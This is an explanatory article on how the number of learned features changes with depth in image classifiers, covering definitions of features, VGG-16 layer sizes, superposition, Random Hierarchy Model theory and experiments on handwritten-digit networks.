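# How the number of learned features changes with depth in image classifiers

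## Layers, units and what counts as a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "7". The usual design is a convolutional neural network. It became standard after 2012, when such a network almost halved the error rates of its best rivals on ImageNet, a collection of about a million web images in 1,000 classes (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015, *Deep learning*). The network passes the picture through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The network learns the rules for these computations from labelled examples during training, so engineers don't have to write them.

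Some unit activations rise and fall with recognisable properties of the picture, such as an edge at a certain angle in an early layer or a wheel in a late one. Researchers call such properties features. Much of the difficulty in measuring how many features each layer learns, and how many it needs in order to classify well, lies in deciding what to count as a feature.

### What a layer computes

A network for handwritten digits makes the simplest example. The one in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, an introductory lesson, takes a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, so its input is 784 numbers running from 0.0 (black) to 1.0 (white). Two middle layers of 16 units follow, and then ten output units, one for each digit. (The 16 was arbitrary: it fitted on the screen.)

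These layers are fully connected, which means that every unit takes input from every number in the layer before. A unit has one weight for each input, plus an extra number, the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation. The most common choice of *f* has been the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this, all the layers together would amount to a single linear map, and adding more of them would not expand what the network can compute.

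A unit's weights determine which pattern raises its activation. A unit with positive weights on a short row of pixels and negative weights just above and below it responds most strongly when the row is bright and the pixels around it are dark. It detects a small horizontal edge, but only at that spot. The University of Washington's course notes *neural networks* point out that the same edge a few pixels lower needs a different unit with its own weights. Digit classifiers can tolerate this limitation because the people who built the standard digit dataset centred every digit in its frame.

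Each unit in a convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, called a filter, which it applies at every position in the image. Its output is therefore a map of activations, one for each position. LeCun and colleagues give two reasons for this design. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so small patches contain distinctive patterns, and a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear in any other. The design also needs far fewer adjustable numbers than a fully connected layer. A first layer of 64 units with 3 × 3 filters on a colour image has 27 weights and one bias per unit, or 1,792 adjustable numbers in all. A fully connected layer of 64 units on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would have more than 9.6 million.

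A unit is one neuron in a fully connected layer or one channel in a convolutional layer. A channel consists of one filter and the feature map it produces. A layer's width is its number of units.

Pooling layers sit between some of the convolutional layers and shrink the maps. A typical one keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block of a map, which halves the map's height and width. Pooling discards some information about where a pattern occurred, so small shifts of the pattern have less effect on the layers above.

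Pooling also enlarges the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit. A unit in the first layer with a 3 × 3 filter has a receptive field three pixels across. A second such layer widens the field to five pixels, and a third widens it to seven. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule for a network with a single path from input to output. A layer with a filter *k* positions wide adds (*k* − 1) × *S* pixels, where *S* is the product of the step sizes (strides) of all earlier layers. After one pooling layer with a stride of two, each further 3 × 3 layer adds four pixels instead of two. After four such pooling layers, it adds 32.

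A unit's theoretical receptive field is an outer limit on the pixels that can influence it. Pixels near the centre of the field can influence the unit through more paths than pixels at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

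### Counting the numbers in VGG-16

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16 as one of a family of networks of increasing depth. VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and applies thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3 × 3 filters, in five blocks. Each block ends with a pooling layer, and three fully connected layers follow the last block. Padding at the borders keeps the maps the same size within a block, so the size of every layer is easy to calculate.

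| Block | Convolutional layers | Units per layer | Positions | Values per layer | Receptive field of the block's last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 3,211,264 | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 1,605,632 | 14 pixels |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 92 pixels |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 100,352 | 196 pixels |

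From the first convolutional layer to the last, the width rises eightfold, from 64 to 512, while the number of positions falls by a factor of 256, so the number of values falls by a factor of 32. The last convolutional layer holds fewer values than the raw image, which has 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). Whether the table shows the network expanding or contracting with depth therefore depends on whether one looks at the width or the number of values. Simonyan and Zisserman fixed all of these sizes before training began, so neither measure is evidence about learning.

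Papers use both "feature" and "neuron" sometimes for a whole channel and sometimes for a channel at one position. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) write that the first few layers of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, have "a few million features", counted by multiplying height, width and channels. A few lines later they describe pooling each channel's map, which reduces the number of features to the number of channels. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal Distill, a neuron is one channel at one position. The introduction to a 2020 series of Distill articles says that the classifier InceptionV1 has around 10,000 "unique" neurons, counting each channel once, however many positions it covers.

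A placed copy is one feature at one image position. For example, an edge detector that the layer applies at 100 positions is one feature with 100 placed copies. If each of the 64 units in VGG-16's first layer stood for exactly one feature, the layer would have 64 features and 3,211,264 placed copies.

Counting features in fully connected layers takes more care because these layers have no shared filters. A digit network uses two units to detect a horizontal edge near the top of the frame and another near the bottom. One can count these as two features or as one feature in two places. Either choice is defensible, but counts from digit networks and convolutional networks are comparable only if the same choice is used for both.

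### Why features are not the same as units

A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, using either one unit or a combination of units. There may not be one unit per feature, which is why the "if" in the VGG-16 example is needed.

The standard way to make this precise treats the activations of a layer's *n* units as a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a feature as a direction in that space. In the notation of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, if features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activations are

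h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is the direction for one feature. A feature with a unit to itself is the special case in which W points along that unit's axis.

Suppose a layer has only two units. One feature raises both activations equally, and another raises the first activation and lowers the second by the same amount. The sum of the activations gives the strength of the first feature and their difference gives the strength of the second, but each unit responds to both features. A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

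One proposed explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The price is interference, since a strong feature then looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, and the price is bearable when features seldom occur together. People often treat polysemantic units and superposition as the same thing. They are not, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues, and the two-unit layer above shows why: its units are polysemantic, but it has only as many features as units. Finding a polysemantic unit therefore does not prove that a layer holds more features than its width. (Whether real classifiers use superposition, and how much, is a matter for evidence.)

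Grouping similar features can also lower the count. Olah and colleagues use "family" for a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as curves at different angles. A layer with eight curve detectors, each for a different angle, can be counted as having eight features or one feature family.

### The textbook sequence

Most introductions to the subject describe a similar progression from simple features in early layers to more complex ones in later layers. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically detects edges at particular orientations and locations, the second detects small arrangements of edges, the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects. Google Research's 2017 blog post announcing the *Feature Visualization* article lists edges, textures, patterns and parts of objects, in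 that order. A textbook chapter, *Learned Features*, describes a progression from edges and simple textures to objects or their parts. For digits, small edges make up strokes such as loops and long lines, and these make up a 9 or a 4.

This account is attractive, but it is a hypothesis. 3Blue1Brown presents the digit version as something one might hope the layers do, and in a later lesson asks whether the trained network does anything like it. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers were divided. Many almost took meaningful units for granted, while others were deeply sceptical and suspected that networks rely mainly on texture and local structure. Olah and colleagues thought part of the problem was a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object.

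Receptive fields make part of the sequence unavoidable. A unit with a field five pixels across cannot respond to a whole dog, whatever its training. A unit with a field of 196 pixels could detect objects, but it could equally well detect fur. Even if the sequence is right in every detail, it describes only the kind of feature at each depth, so we cannot infer from it how many features there are or whether the number rises or falls with depth.

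Feature visualisation, one of the three main techniques for testing what a unit detects, means finding or synthesising images that strongly activate a unit or feature. The synthetic version starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the activation. A person then has to interpret the picture, and *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) names this subjectivity as a major limitation. *Feature Visualization* shows that a single image can mislead. One synthetic image for an InceptionV1 unit suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. But a more varied set of synthetic images, some without eyes, pointed to fur texture, and the photographs that activated the unit included a spoon of roughly the right texture and colour.

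Ablation is switching off units and measuring what the network can no longer do. It gives evidence of what the network uses, while visualisation gives evidence of what a unit responds to. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations, without changing the network, to test what can be read from them. Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the image's class from each layer, but a probe can target any property that has labels. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read the information from the layer, but not whether later layers use it.

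### No count without a method

The number of features in a layer depends on how they are counted, because the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", and the count has no limit. If a feature is a property that people can understand, the count depends on human concepts and leaves out anything the network has found that people have no word for. The third definition, which they had in mind for their own paper, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They conceded that this is slightly circular, and it also makes the count for one network depend on the behaviour of a larger one that may not exist.

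Researchers still used "feature" in different ways in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature broadly as any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and adds that strengthening or suppressing it should change the related behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single units, directions, nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour) and entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

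Counting units gives 512 features for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, whatever the network has learned, because the architecture fixes the number of units. Matching units to a list of labelled concepts can't identify more distinct concepts than the list contains. A sparse autoencoder can't find more features than its dictionary has entries, and the researcher chooses that number in advance.

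## How many features composition allows and the task requires

We can calculate a range for the number of features in a layer from arithmetic alone. The top of the range is the number of different patterns that fit into a receptive field, which grows very rapidly with depth. The bottom is the number of distinctions the classifier has to make in its last layer, which is ten for digits.

If every pixel in an image is either black or white, a 3 × 3 patch can take 2⁹ = 512 forms, a 5 × 5 patch 2²⁵ = 33,554,432, and a 7 × 7 patch about 563 trillion. These are the receptive field sizes of the first three layers in a stack of 3 × 3 filters. The number of possible combinations of features grows similarly fast. If one of 64 features is present at each of the nine positions under a filter, there are 64⁹ possible arrangements, or about 18 quadrillion. VGG-16's second layer, which receives roughly this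 kind of input, has 64 units.

### Why most patterns don't matter

Part of the explanation is that photographs are far from random. Stephens, Mora and colleagues (2008), in *Thermodynamics of natural images*, reduced 45 woodland photographs to black and white and measured the variety of about three million small patches as entropy, in bits. Random 3 × 3 patches would have 9 bits, but the real ones had 6.58, equivalent to 96 equally common patterns out of a possible 512. Real 4 × 4 patches had 11.15 bits out of 16, equivalent to about 2,300 patterns out of 65,536. As patches grow, images therefore use a smaller share of the possible patterns, but the number they use still rises steeply.

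The same authors searched for 4 × 4 patterns that become less probable no matter which single pixel is flipped. They found about 100, many recognisable as edges and lines. A vertical edge alone accounts for six of them, since it can sit in three places and run from dark to light or from light to dark. Counting patterns that differ only in position as one would make the list much shorter.

Larger patches have no such list. Agnihotri, Rameshan and Ghosal (2024), in *Lossless Image Compression Using Multi-level Dictionaries*, collected black-and-white patterns from roughly 638 GB of images. An 8 × 8 patch has 2⁶⁴ possible forms and a 16 × 16 patch has 2²⁵⁶, so even that much data can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A large fraction of the patterns they found were rare. Any count of the "real" patterns at these sizes therefore depends on how rare a pattern can be and still count.

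Tolerance to shifts removes many more distinctions. A sketch of a dog still shows a dog after its lines move slightly. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (Petrini, 2023) reports that image classifiers whose outputs change less under small deformations tend to classify better. This is a correlation, and fully connected networks can be poor at acquiring the tolerance. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) argues from invariance that templates should be generic and edge-like in the first layers and highly specific in higher ones. A network may need more templates when each fits fewer images, but the argument includes no estimate of how many.

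A classifier can discard many of the differences between images of the same class. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without. A digit classifier has to recognise both forms as a 7, but its output doesn't have to distinguish them.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, built this last idea into artificial data, for which they knew the number of features at every level because they had chosen it. They called it the Random Hierarchy Model. The inputs are strings of symbols instead of pictures, but the construction copies the way a face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and an eye consists of edges. It works downwards from the label:

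1. Pick one of *n_c* classes.
2. Replace the class with a group of *s* high-level features, drawn from a vocabulary of *v*. Each class has *m* equivalent groups, and the generator picks one of them at random.
3. Replace each of those features with a group of *s* features from the vocabulary below, again choosing among *m* equivalent groups.
4. Stop after *L* rounds of replacement. The input is the resulting string of *s*^*L* lowest-level features.

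Groups that stand for the same feature are called synonyms. The researchers draw all the groups at random when they set up a task and then keep them fixed. No group may belong to two features, so the input always determines the class. With *v* features and *m* groups for each, a level has *m·v* permitted groups out of *v*^*s* possible ones, so *m·v* cannot exceed *v*^*s*.

Suppose there are eight classes and three levels (*L* = 3), with eight features at each level (*v* = 8). Each class or feature can be written as any of four synonymous pairs (*m* = 4, *s* = 2), so 32 of the 64 possible pairs at each level are permitted. An input has 2³ = 8 positions. Generating it takes seven replacements (one, then two, then four), each with four options, which makes 4⁷ = 16,384 inputs per class and 131,072 altogether.

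| Input positions covered | Possible strings | Permitted strings | Features or classes they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 |
| 8 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 | 8 |

A network that memorised strings would need 512 detectors for stretches of four symbols and 131,072 for whole inputs. If it worked level by level instead, it would have to recognise at most 32 pairs at a time, and grouping the synonyms would leave eight groups to distinguish. A layer that does this grouping needs either eight features or 32, depending on the definition, because it has to recognise all 32 pairs to group them.

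Synonyms are discoverable by counting. Take one pair at one position and tally the classes of the training examples that contain it. Because the researchers drew the groups at random, each pair turns up somewhat more often in some classes than in others. Synonyms have identical class frequencies, since everything above them in the hierarchy is the same. The typical size of these differences, relative to the average, is

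signal ≈ √(*m·v* / *m*^*L*)

and with *P* training examples the sampling error is

noise ≈ √(*n_c·m·v* / *P*)

The two are equal when *P* = *n_c·m*^*L*. The vocabulary size cancels out. In the worked case this gives 8 × 4³ = 512 examples, or one in 256 of the possible inputs. The derivation assumes large *m* and *n_c*, so 512 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### What networks trained on this data did

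Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on many versions of the task and recorded how many examples each needed to bring its error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Convolutional networks with *L* + 1 layers followed the *n_c·m*^*L* rule closely, whatever the vocabulary size. Deep fully connected networks needed about 2^*L* times as many examples. Networks with only two layers needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, as if they were memorising them. Deep networks trained in the "lazy" regime, in which the features hardly change from their random starting values, also failed.

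To see what the successful networks had learned, the researchers swapped groups in the input for their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed. One test used three levels with eight features, eight classes and eight synonyms (so all 64 pairs were permitted). With enough training data, activations in the second layer and above barely changed when the lowest-level synonyms were swapped, those in the third layer and above barely changed for swaps one level up, and so on. These layers no longer encoded which synonym was present, as the level-by-level solution requires. This insensitivity appeared at the same training-set size in all the layers, and the error also fell at that size.

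Composition alone wasn't enough for deep networks to learn the task. When the researchers chose the groups so that every low-level pair was equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. Training won't find a useful intermediate feature unless that feature affects the correlations between small parts of the input and the label.

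The features a network learns also depend on what it has to produce. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes diffusion models, which generate new examples instead of classifying them, trained on the same kind of data. These models learned the local rules first and the long-range ones only with more data, and they needed about *m*^(*L*+1) examples to learn all of them. With an intermediate amount of data, they produced strings that were locally correct but incoherent as a whole. So a network trained to generate can learn the lower vocabularies without the higher ones.

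The same scheme can include shifts. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) padded each feature with *s₀* blank positions and let it appear anywhere in the padded space. With one blank per feature, the worked case grows from 8 positions to 64, and each of the 131,072 inputs can appear in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 layouts. The vocabularies stay the same size. With padding, convolutional networks needed about (*s₀* + 1)² times as many training examples, and networks without shared filters needed about (*s₀* + 1)^*L* times as many. For one blank and three levels, those factors are 4 and 8. Tolerance to shifts and to synonyms emerged at the same training-set size, which may be why tolerance to deformation and accuracy are correlated in real classifiers.

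### The vocabulary sizes are an assumption

None of this shows how the number of features changes with depth in a real classifier, because Cagnetta and colleagues gave every level the same vocabulary size. Their definition does allow the sizes to differ, provided that *m* times the vocabulary size of one level doesn't exceed the *s*-th power of the size below. With pairs (*s* = 2) and four synonyms (*m* = 4), eight features at the bottom allow up to 16 at the next level, then 64, and then 1,024 classes. They also allow eight at the next level, then four, and then two classes. Composition therefore allows the number of features to grow or shrink with depth.

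The fit to real images is also loose. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The estimate assumes three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, but nobody has counted the synonyms in photographs.

Another simplification is that all features at a level are about equally common. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers features with unequal frequencies, starting from a simpler theory in which a network learns each feature separately, once it has appeared in the training data. Suppose the *k*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*). The features likely to appear in *P* examples are those with frequencies above roughly 1/*P*,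 and their number grows as *P*^(1/(1+*a*)). When *a* = 1, the number grows as the square root of *P*, so finding ten times as many features takes a hundred times as much data. In this theory, the number of features a layer has to learn depends on the size of the training set.

### A bound on the number of filters

A different approach is to design a network by hand and count its parts. Nandakumar, Tagade and Liu (2023), in *Why do CNNs excel at feature extraction?*, define a feature as a finite set of tiles, small fixed pictures that each come with a tolerance for mismatch. An image contains the feature if it contains any of the tiles, at any position, and it belongs to a class if it contains all the features of that class. They prove that a network with a single convolutional layer can classify such images without error. The number of filters it uses is

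filters = Σ (4*c* + 4*s*)

where the sum runs over the classes, *s* is the number of tiles in a class (not the group size of the previous model) and *c* is the number of non-zero pixels in those tiles. The count grows in a straight line with the complexity of the features. Say each of ten classes has four features, each feature has five tiles, and each tile has 25 non-zero pixels. Each class then has 20 tiles and 500 pixels, which comes to 2,080 filters, or 20,800 for all ten classes.

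The filters in the construction are 2 × 2 and only supply the terms for comparing a pixel's brightness with a stored value. The fully connected part of the network combines these comparisons into tile detectors, so the filters don't correspond to features one for one. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it or that a smaller one would fail. The paper's tests suggest that much smaller networks do well. One with six filters reached 98–99% accuracy on ten classes with two tiles each, cut from standard sets of digit and clothing images, whereas the formula gives 8,080 filters for that task if each tile has 100 non-zero pixels.

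In another test, the researchers raised the number of tiles per class from 1 to 32 while keeping 320 training images per class. The six-filter network's accuracy fell from 99% to 54% on digits and from 100% to 76% on clothing. The researchers attributed the drop to a shortage of data, but a shortage of filters could also have contributed, since the network still had only six. The fixed tiles are the most artificial part of the set-up, because real eyes and wheels vary continuously. Nandakumar and colleagues expect features that vary in this way to require deeper networks.

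### Theory from 2026: few features in wide layers

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the earlier finding. Under mild conditions on the groups, a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time learns the Random Hierarchy Model from about *m*^*L* examples, ignoring smaller factors. In the proof, each layer learns to map a group to the probabilities of the classes given that group. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so the layer maps them to nearly the same point, and the next layer can treat them as one symbol. The network learns substitutes for the original features, because recovering the exact rules from inputs and labels is impossible in general. Ren and colleagues again assume equal vocabularies, and they bound the width only by some polynomial in the size of the problem,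 which gives no usable number of units.

Width and feature count come apart more clearly in Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. They replace ordinary training with a two-step procedure for each layer. The procedure first scores every direction *u* in the current activations *z* by how well its squared strength goes with the label *y*:

score(*u*) = | average of *y* · (*u·z*)² over the training examples |

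The procedure keeps only the few best directions. It then expands them into a wide layer using random weights and a non-linear function, which gives the next round new combinations to search. The number of directions kept and the number of units are set separately. A direction is worth keeping only if its score stands out from the sampling noise. This noise shrinks as the training set grows, so here too more data supports more features.

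Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, study an example in which all the numbers are known. Each input has 100 random values, which can be multiplied in pairs to give 5,050 different products, including squares. Ten hidden features, each a weighted sum of those products, determine a single number, which determines the label. In their experiment, ten directions stood out from the noise, the same as the number of hidden features. Dandi and colleagues ran their own procedure on the same kind of problem with first layers of 20,000 to 50,000 units, and those layers also had only about ten features to find.

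Finding the ten features first greatly reduces the number of examples the task requires. That number should grow as the 2.5th power of the input size, compared with the fourth power for methods with fixed features. For 100 inputs, this means very roughly 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. The estimate rests partly on a conjecture, and the proven results cover only cases with fewer hidden features than the experiment used.

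Some evidence suggests that real training resembles the two-step procedure. When data and training time were limited, the procedure matched or beat networks trained layer by layer with standard gradient descent at sorting CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles. However, Dandi and colleagues derived it for the early phase of training that starts with very small weights, and they offer it as a simplified stand-in for later training.

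The networks in the Random Hierarchy experiments also had many more hidden units than there were features in the vocabulary. Cagnetta and colleagues made every hidden layer four to eight times *v*^*s* units wide. For a vocabulary of eight features (*v* = 8) grouped in pairs (*s* = 2), that is 256 to 512 units per layer, and widening the layers further changed nothing. In a simplified network they could analyse exactly, the number of independent directions in the trained weights approached *v*, regardless of the number of units.

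## Pixels, edges and strokes in digit classifiers

Handwritten digits are a good first test of the textbook sequence because the images are small and people have clear ideas about what the layers should contain. Most of the experiments use MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 × 28 pixels. According to Michael Nielsen's online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the training digits came from 250 people, half US Census Bureau employees and half high school students, and the test digits came from a different 250 people.

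### A digit network designed by hand

Suppose an engineer chooses all the weights by hand instead of training them. The first layer detects edges facing in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. The second combines edges into twelve parts: four straight strokes at different angles, four arcs, each open on a different side, a small loop, a corner, a crossing and the end of a line. The last layer combines these parts into the ten digits.

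The edge layer is convolutional, with 5 × 5 filters and no padding, so each filter fits at 24 × 24 positions. Pooling reduces the maps to 12 × 12. The filters for strokes and loops are also 5 × 5, so each fits at 8 × 8 positions. At each position, a filter covers 14 × 14 pixels of the original image, enough for a loop or a long section of a stroke.

| Layer | Features | Positions | Placed copies |
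|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 (brightness) | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Edges | 8 | 24 × 24 | 4,608 |
| Strokes and loops | 12 | 8 × 8 | 768 |
| Digits | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The edge layer has fewer distinct features than either of the two layers after it, but it is by far the largest layer when every placed copy of a feature is counted. It has almost six times as many copies as the image has pixels.

The copies still matter for classification. A 6 and a 9 each consist of a loop and a tail, so the output unit for 9 needs positive weights from the loop detector's copies in the upper half of the image, and the unit for 6 needs them from the lower half. A network that recorded only whether a loop was present would confuse the two digits. The counts of eight and twelve, however, are design choices. An engineer could distinguish four edge directions or sixteen, or separate large loops from small ones.

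### Learning the same edge in many places

A convolutional layer with eight 5 × 5 filters has 208 parameters, since each filter has 25 weights and a bias. To compute the same features, a fully connected layer needs a separate unit for each filter at each position. That makes 4,608 units, each with 784 weights and a bias, or about 3.6 million parameters. All but 25 of each unit's weights would have to be close to zero.

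The bigger difficulty is learning the copies, because each one needs its own examples. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so an image leaves the weights on its black pixels unchanged. A horizontal edge near the top of a digit can therefore improve a detector for that spot, but not one near the bottom. In a convolutional layer, all 576 positions help update the same 25 weights, so an edge detector learned at one position can be used at every other.

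3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* points out that training a fully connected network ignores which pixels are next to each other. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network would learn just as well.

### What plain networks learn

Nielsen's textbook illustrates the usual expectation with four hidden units that each detect one piece of a 0. When all four are active, the output unit for 0 receives good evidence that the image is a 0. Nielsen calls this only a heuristic and says a trained network need not work that way.

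The digit classifier in the 3Blue1Brown lessons has two middle layers of 16 units. After training, it classified about 96% of new digits correctly, but its first-layer weights looked "almost random", with loose, blobby patterns instead of small edges. When the input was random noise, the network classified it as a 5 with high confidence.

This is a weak test of whether digit networks lack edge detectors, because 16 units could detect each of eight edge directions at only two positions. A layer that narrow probably does better with broad patterns that each cover much of the image. Such patterns are workable partly because every first-layer unit in a fully connected network receives all 784 pixels, so it isn't restricted to small features. The digits are also centred, so ink in a fixed region is informative by itself. For example, a bright patch in the middle of the frame is evidence against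 a 0.

The first layers of convolutional digit networks don't contain a tidy set of edges, even though these networks have small receptive fields and shared filters. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen shows the 20 filters of one such network. Many have distinct light and dark regions, so they respond to some spatial pattern, but it is hard to tell what most of them detect. They are not Gabor filters, the striped patches that engineers have traditionally used to detect edges at particular angles. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for digits, had only six filters in its first layer, so a working digit classifier can start with very few, though its designers chose that number.

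### Sparsity and the length of a stroke

Stroke-like features do appear when training limits how many units can be active at once. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained networks to reproduce digits from a middle layer of 1,000 units. This kind of training needs no labels. For each image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the activations of all 1,000 units.
2. Keep the *k* largest and set the rest to zero.
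3. Rebuild the image by adding up the patterns of those *k* units, each multiplied by its activation.
4. Adjust the weights of the *k* active units to reduce the squared error.

With *k* = 100, the features were very local. With *k* = 40, they were longer strokes, since fewer units had to represent the whole digit. With *k* = 10, they were so global that they no longer divided digits into parts.

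To compare the features, Makhzani and Frey kept them fixed and trained a linear classifier on them. The error rate was 1.54% for *k* = 40, 1.35% for *k* = 25 and 2.10% for *k* = 10, compared with 7.20% for a linear classifier on raw pixels. The classifier could use more than *k* units, and for *k* = 25 it used the 75 largest activations. Makhzani and Frey considered the *k* = 100 features too primitive for a linear classifier, but potentially useful as a starting point for a deeper network.

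The layer had 1,000 units at every value of *k*, so its width doesn't show whether it contains fragments, strokes or nearly whole digits. The number of units that learn anything also depends on the training schedule. When *k* was small from the start, some units became tied to groups of similar images in the first few passes through the data, and others stopped learning. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting at *k* = 100 and lowering it gradually over the first half of training.

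The features also improved ordinary classifiers trained with labels. A network that started from random weights had an error rate of 1.60%, compared with 1.08% when it started from the *k* = 25 features and 0.97% when it started from two layers of such features.

Sparsity has a similar effect with photographs, but the learned features are not strokes. Makhzani and Frey applied the same method with *k* = 50 to 8 × 8 patches of CIFAR-10 photographs and obtained localised Gabor filters. On a set of photographs of toys, with 4,000 units, the best of the three settings they reported was *k* = 150. The digit results also conflict with the order of the textbook sequence, because the strokes appeared in the first layer, with no layer of edges beneath them.

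### Visualising deeper layers

First-layer weights can be displayed directly as an image, but weights in later layers apply to other units' activations. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) therefore used synthetic feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to raise a unit's activation. They held the image's overall strength constant because the procedure could otherwise raise the activation just by making the image stronger. For a first-layer unit, the resulting image has the same pattern as the unit's weights.

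They applied the method to two kinds of network with three hidden layers, trained without labels on 2.5 million distorted digits. First-layer units in such networks often detect strokes. Patterns for third-layer units were more complex, and some looked like "pseudo-digits". When they repeated the search from nine random starting images, most runs for a unit ended in roughly the same pattern, which suggests that each unit responded mainly to one pattern. They report similar observations for networks that were then trained with labels.

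This supports the claim that complexity increases with depth, but it doesn't give a feature count, because the published pictures show 36 units from each layer. The pictures also depend on the method. One of the networks could generate images, so Erhan and colleagues used a second technique on it, fixing one unit at its maximum and letting the network produce examples. For second-layer units, the average of these examples looked like a whole digit or two overlaid digits, while the patterns from the first technique looked more like parts. Someone sorting the same units into "strokes" and "digits" could get different totals from the two sets of pictures.

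On natural images, the results held up only for small patches. Erhan and colleagues found gratings and corner detectors in the deeper layers with patches of 12 × 12 pixels, but at 20 × 20 pixels the search no longer converged on a single pattern for each unit. They suspected that the method had worked on digits and small patches because those images are relatively simple.

### Reading the features from the weights

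With a change to the architecture, it is possible to extract features without feeding in any images. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used a bilinear layer, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of passing one sum through a function such as ReLU. The score for a digit is then a sum over pairs of inputs, and standard algebra (an eigendecomposition) turns it into

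score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where *x* is the input, each *v* is a pattern, and each λ is the weight of that pattern. A positive λ makes the pattern evidence for the digit, and a negative one makes it evidence against. The sum is exactly equivalent to the layer's own computation, so nothing is lost in the translation.

In the analysed digit classifier, the score for a 5 had 512 such terms, but only a small fraction had weights large enough to matter. The two strongest positive patterns detected the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, at slightly different positions. The next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative patterns were harder to interpret, but generally matched signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. For some digits, the leading patterns resembled the whole digit. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about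 0.01%. Across all ten digits, that leaves a few dozen patterns for the entire layer, some of them overlapping.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to decide whether an image resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its negative, with black and white exchanged. They found one large positive λ and almost nothing else, and its pattern was the target image.

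It is still somewhat unclear whether each pattern should count as one feature or two. Because the formula squares *v·x*, an image can activate a pattern by matching either its positive or negative regions. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same technique, reports some evidence that the two sets of regions contain different orientations of a digit.

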